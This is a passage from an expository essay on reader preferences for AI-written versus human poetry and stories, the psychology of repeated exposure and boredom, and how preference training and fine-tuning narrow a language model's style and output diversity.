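The experiment that prompted Lasky's remark allows a rough comparison between what readers like at first and what lasts, because most of its human poets had been famous for generations. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, who published it in 2024, compared poems by well-known poets with poems ChatGPT 3.5 had written in their styles. Readers liked the AI poems more and were also more likely to think a person had written them.

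Dataconomy's *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (2024) summarises a second experiment, in which 696 new participants rated poems for qualities such as beauty and emotional impact. Porter and Machery told one group that people had written the poems, another that an AI had, and told a third nothing. Participants gave lower ratings when they believed an AI had written the poems. Those told nothing often rated the AI poems higher than the human ones.

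Porter and Machery's explanation is that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for inexperienced poetry readers to understand. One participant complained that a poem by T. S. Eliot made no sense and could not have come from anyone with feelings. Hume would see this as a clear case of judges lacking practice. Eliot's reputation has lasted for a century among people who read a great deal of poetry, while these participants were reacting to a few lines they may never have seen before. Reputation is an imperfect measure of lasting value, since schools and anthologies help sustain it, but a model trained on these readers' choices would clearly have moved away from Eliot.

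ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and researchers using later models have not always found that readers prefer the AI text. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes research in which stories by the then-latest version of ChatGPT came out nearly as good as human stories, but not better. Experience with fiction does not guarantee a preference for human writing, however. Lawrence (2025), a fantasy novelist, ran an informal test in which fantasy readers gave AI stories the higher average rating. The only author who had submitted answers by the time the results were posted chose two AI stories as the best. The literary professionals mentioned earlier strongly preferred human writing, but they were comparing different texts.

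### The effect of an AI label

Raters may also be judging who they think wrote a text. Raj, Berg and Seamans report the largest set of experiments on this in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026). Their 16 experiments, with 27,491 participants, kept the text the same and changed only what people believed about its author. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, participants' ratings were 6.2% lower on average when they believed an AI had been involved.

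*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the team's repeated attempts to eliminate the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated. Five experiments varied the form (poetry or prose), the point of view (first or third person), the mood, and the characters, who were people, aliens, animals or robots. In another, some of the 3,590 participants judged the text as art and others judged qualities such as coherence and logic. In five more, participants first read about the abilities of AI or learned that the program had a name and a gender. Two tested whether the label gave people mixed feelings, but it only made them more negative. The last three, which included award-winning stories actually written by people, presented the AI as a tool that a human writer had used. Participants marked the work down as much as if the AI had written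 it alone.

Nothing reliably removed the penalty. Perceived authenticity was the best statistical explanation for it. Readers who believed an AI was involved found the writing less authentic and liked it less. But the same participants rated authenticity and liking, so a general dislike of AI could have lowered both.

In *Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, with an authorship label that was sometimes false (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Participants rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026). They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. ChatGPT stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot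 tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

Different people in the study saw different labels, and nobody rated a story, learned where it came from and then rated it again. Some accounts of the study wrongly suggest that readers liked the ChatGPT stories until they learned the truth. The experiment measured how much a label matters to someone starting a story, which may differ from how she would feel if she discovered the author afterwards. If the 6.2% penalty from the other experiments applied to these stories, it would roughly cancel ChatGPT's 6% lead in quality, and honestly labelled human and AI stories would score about the same.

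In two further experiments, about 900 people could not tell the two kinds of story apart better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

An experiment that only compares text labelled as AI with text labelled as human cannot show whether readers are marking AI down or marking people up. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), a study of persuasive writing, supports the second explanation. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* also included a condition without labels, and its results point the other way for personal stories. Without labels, participants' average empathy was 4.01 for human stories and 3.83 for ChatGPT's. With the author disclosed, the averages were 4.10 and 3.61, so the AI stories lost more than the human ones gained.

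### Whether the label effect is a bias

When people rate a story lower because of its author, they sometimes seem to be misjudging the text and sometimes seem to care about something besides the text.

Marking a text down because it is labelled as AI-written is more likely to be a mistake when the question concerns only the words on the page. Knowing who wrote a story does not change how coherent it is, yet participants whom Raj and colleagues asked to judge coherence and logic still penalised AI. *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, reports the same bias on a narrower question. In its experiment, 556 people and several language models decided which of two texts better captured a particular style, with some of the labels swapped. The same text got significantly different ratings depending on its label. The language models were biased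 as well, so an AI judge that is told who wrote a text is not a neutral check on human raters.

People may also overstate how much authorship matters to them. Abel and Johnson gave about 650 Americans the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were told that Brown wrote it, and the rest knew it was AI-generated. The second group rated the story lower, but spent as long reading it and would pay and work as much to read the ending. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The result suggests that the label affected participants' ratings more than their behaviour, though curiosity about how a story ends may be too crude a measure of its value.

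The case for counting authorship is that a work of art is partly something one person does for others. Klinge and colleagues distinguish a work's aesthetic value, roughly its beauty, from its artistic value, which depends on what the artist communicates and how well. A poem about losing a child is partly testimony. If nobody lost a child, the reader has been misled about what she was responding to, and she isn't wrong to value the poem less once she finds out. Likewise, the lack of intention that Klinge and colleagues count against AI writing is a fact about its source, so readers can consider it only if someone tells them.

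An early version of the label research fits this defence well. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found that the AI label had a negative effect for emotionally evocative first-person poems, where it matters most whether someone is really speaking. The full set of experiments fits it less well. Readers also penalised third-person stories and stories about robots, and they penalised a person who had used AI as a tool as heavily as AI working alone. Someone who valued the human contribution would presumably give partial credit for a partial contribution. Authorship can be a legitimate part of a work's value, but the measured penalty seems too uniform to reflect only that.

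For training, the uniformity is helpful. Raters usually compare two outputs that both came from a model. If knowing this lowers their opinion of each by the same amount $c$, the reward gap does not change:

$$(r_A - c) - (r_B - c) = r_A - r_B$$

Even if readers mark down AI-written stories purely out of prejudice, the ranking of model outputs still holds. But the developer can't use it to predict how much readers will value the winning story once they know an AI wrote it, because the ratings only compare model outputs with each other.

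The penalty no longer cancels out when raters compare human writing with AI writing, or when they try to guess which is which. Their guesses are poor, and the errors are systematic. Porter and Machery's readers mistook difficult human poems for AI work, so raters who mark down whatever seems artificial may penalise difficult human poets such as Eliot.

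## Why liking changes with familiarity

Porter and Machery's participants read a few poems once and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. The study did not measure whether they would still prefer those poems after ten readings, or after a month in which every poem they read had the same easy style. Raters who supply training data are in much the same position, so their choices show what they like at first but not what they would still like after long exposure.

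Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how liking changes with repetition, mostly using nonsense words, paintings, songs and advertisements. Liking often rises over the first few encounters and falls later. How soon it starts to fall depends on the kind of material, and possibly on how good it is.

### Comfort, boredom and fashion

The mere-exposure effect is people's tendency to like something more when they have encountered it before. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) recounts a well-known example from Oregon State University, where someone attended a course covered entirely by a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly.

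Processing fluency is how easily a reader or viewer takes something in. Repetition increases it, but a text can also be fluent on first reading. The ferry pilot's Opening A is easy to follow because most readers have read about secretive rivers before. Many psychologists think fluency explains much of the mere-exposure effect. On this account, people find a thing easier to take in the second time and mistake that ease for a merit of the thing.

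Habituation means responding less to something as it recurs. Someone who moves in beside a railway soon stops noticing the trains, without necessarily disliking them. Boredom is unpleasant and makes people want something else, as when a shop assistant hears the same Christmas song forty times in a week. Fashion depends on what other people do. Parents who have never used the name Jennifer may love it and still reject it because the nursery already has three Jennifers.

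### How large the effect is

Robert Zajonc made the mere-exposure effect famous in 1968. According to Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect*, he cited evidence that people think better of common words than rare ones, of people they meet often, and of music they know. But in each case, liking could also cause the familiarity, as when people replay music because they like it. So Zajonc also ran experiments in which he showed people nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times, varying which ones appeared most often. People gave higher ratings to whatever they had seen more, though they had no other reason to prefer it.

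In a later experiment, Zajonc and William Kunst-Wilson found that people preferred shapes they had seen too briefly to recognise. If the effect doesn't require remembering the earlier encounter, a rater may favour a familiar phrase without knowing she has seen it before.

Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis combined about 200 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. In 2017, Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose with exposure and then fell, across 268 curves fitted to results from 81 articles. This held for visual material but not for sounds, so the overplayed song may be a less typical example of the pattern than it seems.

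The effect is weakest for the material that most resembles creative work. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) cites effects of 0.22 standard deviations for Chinese characters and 0.41 for polygons, but notes that works of art seem to resist the effect. It doesn't always appear for other material either, and *The Psychologist* describes a study of faces that found no effect.

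### Why the curve turns down

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne offered two explanations for the inverted U. One is that people find very simple, familiar works dull and very strange ones confusing, so they prefer something in between. Repetition makes any work less novel, so a difficult piece of music may become more enjoyable as a listener gets used to it, while a simple tune that was pleasant at first becomes dull.

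Berlyne's other explanation, from 1970, relates liking to the number of encounters. Each encounter makes a thing easier and more comfortable to take in, but also more tedious. The gain in ease has a limit, because once someone takes a thing in without effort, repetition can't make it much easier. Tedium keeps growing. A simple formula captures the idea:

$$L(n) = a\,(1 - e^{-n/k}) - b\,n$$

Here $L(n)$ is the change in liking after $n$ earlier encounters, $a$ is the most that ease can add, $k$ sets how slowly the ease builds up, and $b$ is how much liking each encounter takes away through tedium. With invented values of 3 points on a ten-point scale for $a$, 5 for $k$ and 0.08 for $b$, liking peaks at about ten encounters, which is where some research on advertising finds the peak.

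| Earlier encounters | Gain from ease | Loss from tedium | Change in liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.08 | +0.46 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 0.40 | +1.50 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.80 | +1.79 |
| 20 | 2.95 | 1.60 | +1.35 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 3.20 | −0.20 |

Liking peaks when one more encounter adds as much tedium as ease, at $n = k \ln(a/kb)$, or 5 × ln 7.5 ≈ 10 encounters. After about 37 encounters, liking is back where it started.

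If $a/k$ is smaller than $b$, liking falls from the first repetition. This could happen to a very conventional text, which is already so easy to read that repetition can hardly make it easier. Its $a$ might be only 0.3, and 0.3/5 is 0.06, which is less than 0.08. Such a text's fluency helps it win a first comparison but would also leave it with the least to gain from later readings.

Experiments with paintings have not settled whether repeated viewing increases liking more for complex works than for simple ones. Berlyne found that repetition favoured complex abstract paintings over simple ones. Cutting (2003) points out that Zajonc and colleagues found the reverse in 1972. Philip Brickman's team found that repetition could raise or lower liking, depending on whether people had responded favourably at the start.

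### Impressionists in the lecture hall

Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell, tested whether mere exposure helps famous paintings stay famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each matched by artist, style, period and subject. Over 20 months, he and an assistant searched Cornell's library books for the pictures and found 4,232 reproductions. When he asked 166 students which picture in each pair they liked better, they chose the one that appeared in more books 59% of the time, though they recognised less than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had seen much less art, chose the more often reproduced picture only 51% of the time in a smaller set of pairs.

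The students may have picked the better pictures, which would also be the ones that publishers like to print. To test this, Cutting began 21 lectures with another class by showing slides of individual pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. By the end, he had shown the less-published picture in each pair four times and the more-published one once. The 116 students who then compared the pairs chose the more-published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class.

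In the Bradley–Terry model, a change from 57% to 48% shifts the reward gap by about 0.36. A few two-second glances therefore shifted preferences by almost as much as the 0.4 gap between the two ferry pilot openings.

Cutting concludes that museums and publishers help maintain the canon by repeatedly showing the public the same pictures. The lectures show that exposure can change preferences between good paintings, but not that it accounts for all of the famous pictures' original lead, some of which may come from quality. The children's answers fit both explanations, since children lack both exposure to Impressionism and the practice that Hume thought a critic needs.

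### Paintings that get worse

All of Cutting's pictures were by admired artists, so his experiments couldn't show what repetition does to bad art. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested this in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), using paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics".

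The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* describes a study of more than 100 students. During classes, the researchers showed one group some of the paintings once and others four or five times. A control group saw none until the end, when both groups rated every painting. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), the exposed group had 57 students, who saw the paintings over seven weeks and then rated 60 images on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Thomas Kinkade painting, the less they liked it.

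According to the Tennessee account, ratings of Millais's paintings did not change significantly, but according to the Leeds account, students came to like them more. Neither account reports the drop in liking seen with Kinkade's paintings.

Meskin compares a Kinkade painting to a badly made pint of ale, whose faults may not all be obvious at the first sip but will be after a few drinks. Likewise, students who saw a Kinkade once may not have noticed how garish the colours were or how hackneyed the scene was. If this is right, repetition gives people time to judge a painting, as well as making them comfortable or bored with it.

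This matters for training because a fall in liking could then mean that the first judgement was mistaken. Suppose readers love Opening A but tire of it by the fifth reading. If they are only bored, their first judgement was sound for a single reading. But if they have noticed that they learn nothing about Ruth from the image, their first judgement lacked validity as well as stability, and the developer should give more weight to the later judgement.

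The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Kinkade's pictures may become tedious faster simply because they are bright, simple and much alike. Students may also have disliked them slightly from the start, and repetition may have strengthened the dislike, as in some of Brickman's results. *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019) reports that liking fell for negative images shown too briefly for conscious viewing, so people can turn against an image without studying its flaws. Meskin and colleagues reply that Kinkade's cosy landscapes are not "negative" in psychologists' usual sense.

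Rating the paintings again after a long break would help researchers distinguish boredom from better judgement. A year without Kinkade should restore much of the students' liking if they were bored, but not if they had learned to see what was wrong with the paintings. Researchers would also need more than two artists, chosen by people who don't know how the ratings turned out.

*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) suggests repeated exposure as a rough test of quality, since people should come to like good art more and bad art less. The team also mentions dropping the painter Armen Eloyan from a planned follow-up because his supposedly bad paintings had grown on them. Choosing the materials this way would make the follow-up partly circular, because excluding bad paintings that people come to like makes it more likely that the study will find liking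 for bad art falls with exposure.

Repetition doesn't reliably increase liking for paintings with no reputation for being bad, either. Smith showed 87 people 32 of 64 abstract paintings three times each, then asked how much they liked each of the 64. The repeated and new paintings both averaged 2.85 out of 5. In another experiment, with 166 people and 20 of the paintings, the liking scores were almost identical (2.97 and 2.98). But people who rated how much the paintings moved them gave the new ones 3.19 and the repeated ones 2.96.

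### When advertisements wear out

Advertisers pay for every repetition, so they have reason to find out where liking peaks. They call the decline after the peak wear-out. Schmidt and Eisend's meta-analysis, *Advertising Repetition* (2015), found that in experiments people's attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall rose in a straight line and did not level off before the eighth exposure. An advertiser who tracks only recall could therefore miss the point at which people begin to like the advertisement less.

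The figure of ten is an average over many advertisements and experiments, and enjoyment can fall much sooner. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a painting for three periods of 15 seconds, and their happiness with it fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. These experiments measured pleasure from moment to moment, which can fade while someone's general opinion of the song stays the same.

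The peak can also come later if researchers measure something other than liking. WARC, a marketing research service, reports that Burton, Gollins and colleagues challenged the usual advice of three to ten exposures to an ad. They measured intention to buy and found that more exposures worked better, partly, they suggest, because people now use so many media.

Advertisers often try to delay wear-out by varying the advertisement. Schuman (1990) compared cosmetic variation, which changes things such as the picture or layout but keeps the message, with substantive variation, which changes the arguments. Over repeated exposures, cosmetic changes helped more when people had little reason to care about the product, and new arguments helped more when they had more reason to care. A chatbot that answers different questions in the same style is closer to substantive variation.

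### When a whole culture moves on

The psychologist Colin Martindale argued in *The Clockwork Muse* (1990) that habituation drives artistic change. Audiences respond less to devices they already know, so each generation of poets has to go further to have the same effect. At first, poets push the existing style towards stranger images and more remote comparisons. When they can't take it any further, they adopt a new style, in which milder images seem fresh again.

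Martindale tested this by using a computer to count different kinds of words in several centuries of British and French poetry. By his measures, the language tended to become more varied and surprising over time. Dreamlike imagery rose and fell in cycles, and the falls tended to coincide with new styles. This fits the theory, but word counts are a crude measure of surprise, and the upward trend could have other causes, such as changes in education or in who wrote poetry. Poets also read far more poetry than most people, so they may abandon a style before ordinary readers tire of it.

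First names are a cleaner test of fashion because they all cost the same and nobody advertises them. In *A Matter of Taste* (2000), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson found that names rise and fall in popularity even when no outside event explains the change. When a film star seems to have made a name popular, the name was often already rising. New favourites tend to sound like earlier ones, so parents can choose a name that feels familiar but isn't yet common. Lieberson thought tastes often keep moving in one direction for years because going back to an earlier style would look dated.

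The two theories differ on who would tire of a chatbot's style. If Martindale's habituation is the cause, heavy users should tire of it first, and people who rarely see it should hardly be affected. If fashion is the cause, even a light user may turn against the style once she hears that everyone's emails sound like that.

Repetition does not always end in boredom. People have read *Hamlet* for centuries, and familiarity seems only to increase their affection for it. Readers may keep noticing new things in a work with a great deal in it, and if repetition reveals quality, they should still like the best works after many readings.

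But readers get much longer breaks from lasting works than from a chatbot's style. Someone who rereads a favourite poem once a year takes forty years to read it forty times, with a year to recover after each reading, while someone who reads twenty chatbot answers a day meets forty examples of the same style in two days. New readers also replace those who have tired of a work, and Cutting's results suggest that a work's fame leads to repeated exposure, which helps to sustain that fame. We also hear little about the many works that people loved at first and then forgot.

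A work can also stay popular after its style goes out of fashion. Readers still admire *Paradise Lost*, but a new epic in Milton's style would probably find few readers today. For a language model, whether people still like the style matters more than whether they still like any one work, because the model keeps producing new examples of the style.

### One style, thousands of times

Laboratory experiments usually repeat a single picture or advertisement, but a chatbot's users see the same habits of phrasing in a recipe, a condolence letter and a story. The new subject matter should slow boredom. Comfort can also spread from one item to another. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found in 2000 that people who had repeatedly seen certain figures also gave higher ratings to new figures that resembled them. It is less clear whether boredom spreads as easily, and the answer largely determines whether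 users tire of a style.

Suppose that each new text in a style adds a tenth as much ease and tedium as an exact repetition. Under the earlier formula, liking would then peak after about 100 encounters instead of 10, and return to its starting point after about 375. Someone who reads twenty answers a day would reach that point in under three weeks, or in about six months if the fraction were a hundredth.

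The formula can't be used to predict the effect of thousands of encounters. For 2,000 exact repetitions, it predicts a fall of 157 points on a ten-point scale. Real tedium must level off, and it probably fades between encounters. Laboratory sessions often leave little time for this recovery. Participants also have to keep looking, whereas a chatbot user can skim, stop reading or ask for a different style. A user who only wants a refund may not care much about style. A month-long trial of a friendly chatbot is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a laboratory session spent looking at polygons.

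Whether readers notice a style may also matter. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each additional exposure to pictures of invented products raised their attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers drew attention to how unfamiliar the products were, each exposure added only 0.03 points. If something similar happens with writing, a style may benefit from familiarity until readers learn to spot it.

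The research therefore suggests that people will often like a new style more as it becomes familiar, and that heavy users are likely to tire of it later unless they get variety or rest. First-day ratings are collected before either change. Their ranking of the styles still holds if users tire of every style at the same rate, but not if they tire of some faster.

For example, suppose readers initially like the lyrical style of Opening A one point more than the dry style of Opening B. Both styles gain equally from ease, but tedium grows by 0.08 points per repetition for the lyrical style and 0.04 for the dry one. A's lead disappears after 25 exact repetitions, or after 250 different texts in the same style if each counts as a tenth of a repetition. A rater who compares the two openings on her first day will choose A, and a model trained on that choice will still write in the lyrical style after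 250 texts, when she no longer prefers it.

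## How training on preferences narrows style

A chatbot's answers to different requests tend to resemble each other in style. Zhang and colleagues reproduce three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind.

Model style consists of the recurring words, constructions and forms that make a model's output recognisable. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs narrow to a few typical ones. The two often occur together, but a model could have a recognisable style and still write about anything, as many novelists do.

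Training on preferences can make a model's stories repetitive even though no rater asked for repetition, because each rater compares only two outputs at a time. A rater who prefers a story about a character named Elara to one about a dying star is making a reasonable choice between the two, and other raters make similar choices about other prompts. Nobody sees how often Elara appears across all the stories, so the choices contain no information about how much readers value variety. The reward model then gives each story a score that doesn't depend on how many similar stories the language model has already written. Only the KL penalty favours variety, and only as much of it as the starting model had.

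### From a slight bias to a narrow range

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to typicality bias, raters' lean towards the conventional. To measure how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. They then assume that the reward has three parts:

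$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $q$ is the output's true quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model, $\alpha$ is the weight that raters give to typicality, and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If $\alpha$ is positive, raters give the more typical of two equally good outputs a higher reward.

Putting this biased reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

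$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,(\alpha/\beta) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The $c(x)$ term has gone because it multiplies every answer to the same prompt by the same amount. The last factor is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$, so it combines with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the front:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,q(x,y)/\beta}$$

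Equally good outputs have the same quality factor, so it cancels. Training then raises the base model's probabilities for these outputs to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to one. Any power above one shifts probability from the less likely outputs to the more likely ones.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the power is 6.7, so the odds of the first joke against the second rise from 5:3 to about 31:1.

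| | Base model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical joke | 50% | 59% | 97% |
| Second joke | 30% | 27% | 3% |
| Third joke | 20% | 14% | 0.2% |

Without typicality bias, the power would be one, and the model would keep telling the jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time at any value of $\beta$. So in this account, the bias removes variety among equally good outputs, not reward optimisation by itself, and it would do so even if the reward model predicted raters' choices perfectly.

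### How strong the bias is

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

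They also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. One of these datasets, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, so replacing human raters with an AI judge may not remove the bias.

The evidence that raters lean towards typical answers is fairly good, but the size of the effect on a trained model is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), whereas the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole output. If each coffee joke is 20 tokens long, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token is equivalent to about 0.03 for the whole joke. With $\beta = 0.1$, the power is then about 1.3, and the probability of the most typical joke rises from 50% to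 55% instead of to 97%. The table therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

One of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, and clear writing is often easier for a base model to predict. Some of the estimated $\alpha$ could therefore be a reasonable preference for clarity. The HelpSteer raters were also judging how helpful an answer was, and someone who wants a conventional explanation of a tax form may not want a conventional poem. However, the finding that readers preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets suggests that many people do want conventional poems.

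Reward models may add their own bias toward common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the scores with how often each word occurs in English. All ten models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent words when the question was about the best thing ever, and seven did when it was about the worst.

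Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which could explain much of this. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". They suspect that the effect comes from pretraining, since developers build reward models from language models that have already learned which words are common. If so, a reward model could favour typical text even when its raters had no such preference. But one-word answers to odd questions are very different from stories, and the researchers did not train a language model on these rewards to see what it would write.

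### Words that models overuse

Typicality bias explains why a model might keep telling the same joke, but it explains less well why models became known for words such as "delve" and "intricate", which most people rarely use. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) looked for the source of such words by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with a version that had been through instruction training and preference training. The researchers gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them continue the text.

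The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the trained model used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" as a verb rose from about 4 to 125. The trained model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of them significantly more than the human authors had in the real second halves.

To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve" and picked 30 pairs of similar length from the rest. In each pair, one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people to choose between paired versions, in countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Nearly half failed the checks for attention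 and speed, which left 4,039 choices.

Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. Training can magnify this small preference. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. If a model starts out equally likely to write either version, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would lead it to write the one with more overused words about 72% of the time.

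This still falls well short of the 80-fold increase for "nuanced", and participants chose the heavy version less often when it contained that word (46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs). Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. Raters who had never heard complaints about AI vocabulary might have reacted differently, but the researchers noticed the pattern only after the experiment and would need more data to test it.

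Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues define it, also does not easily explain the rise of "nuanced". Raising the base model's probabilities to a power favours words that were already the most likely choice at some point in a text, and the base model hardly ever wrote "nuanced". Raters may instead have rewarded such words as signs of sophistication. Juzek and Ward mention that people skimming unfamiliar text might take certain words as evidence of quality. If so, model style reflects at least two preferences, readers' preference for what is easy and familiar and hurried raters' additional preference for what sounds expert.

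Models also overuse some constructions. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines one in which a writer corrects an idea just put forward, as in "It wasn't a bridge, it was a promise." The paper traces the overuse partly to sales copy and motivational posts in web text, but calls preference training "probably the decisive" source. It acknowledges that this is an inference from research on single words, because its own measurements compare trained models with people and include no base model.

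GPT-4.1-mini overuses words with similar meanings in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave the model the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its continuations with the originals. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including unrelated ones.

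The English figures probably exaggerate the habit, because Juzek set the model to choose its most likely next word every time. A word only slightly more likely than the alternatives would always be chosen, whereas ordinary chatbot settings allow more variation. The recurrence across languages is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the habit involves ideas as well as particular English words. It doesn't show which training stage is responsible, because GPT-4.1-mini had been through all of them.

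Juzek also found that the overused words became more common in news writing after ChatGPT appeared. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, use of the 20 most overused words in each language rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by 15.1% on average across all 34, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. Some of the articles may contain AI-written text, and some journalists may have picked up the words from reading it. Either way, later models trained on this news will assign these words higher probabilities than earlier models did.

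### Imitation, pretraining and chat templates

Before preference training, developers usually train the base model to imitate example answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, could also narrow the model's output. To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers need a model whose developers have released a copy after every stage.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the base model of Olmo 3, an open model family, with two lines of models trained from it. The Think line learned to reason at length from about 2.3 million examples written by two other AI models. The Instruct line started from the first stage of Think and learned from a broader mix of examples. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 outputs and measured how much they differed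 in meaning.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on poems by Tülu 3. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after DPO. The table shows each loss as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Model line | Tasks | Lost during imitation | Lost during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 15 varied tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 15 varied tasks | 38% | 23% |
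| Tülu 3 (70B) | Poems | 54% | 22% |

In all three lines, imitation removed more variety than preference training did. This weakens the claim that typicality bias among raters is the main cause of mode collapse, and part of this evidence comes from the paper that makes the claim. In Tülu 3, DPO still removed about half of the diversity that remained after imitation. It had little effect on the Think line, perhaps because imitation had left so little to remove.

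The Olmo results can't directly show whether human raters caused the narrowing, because AI models supplied or judged many of the DPO pairs. Instruct and Think also differ in more than their data, since Instruct began from a copy of Think that had already narrowed. Instruct's broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which suggests that developers can undo some of the narrowing with more varied examples.

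The effects of imitation and preference training are also hard to separate because AI models now write many of the example answers. Some of the Instruct examples came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, all of which OpenAI had already trained on preferences. If raters' choices had narrowed those models' style, Olmo could have picked up the narrower style during imitation, without any rater judging Olmo's answers. To find out whether preference training causes the narrowing, developers would need to repeat the test with examples written only by people.

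Reinforcement learning can also leave variety almost intact. Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without imitation or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. On creative writing, where their training had included no reward for quality, they kept nearly all of it, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

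The Think and Instruct models, by contrast, beat the base model on stories more than 97% of the time. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories contained the equivalent of about seven distinct ones, and the trained models' contained fewer than three. Some of the lost variety was presumably bad writing. For tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured how much of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct outputs. It was 83% when the task was to follow exact instructions, but only 38% on one set of programming problems. Stories can't be checked this way, so nobody knows how many of the missing ones were worth keeping.

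The trained models' stories also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but their meanings became more similar. In the Think line, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A developer who monitored only wording would therefore have concluded that the stories were becoming more varied.

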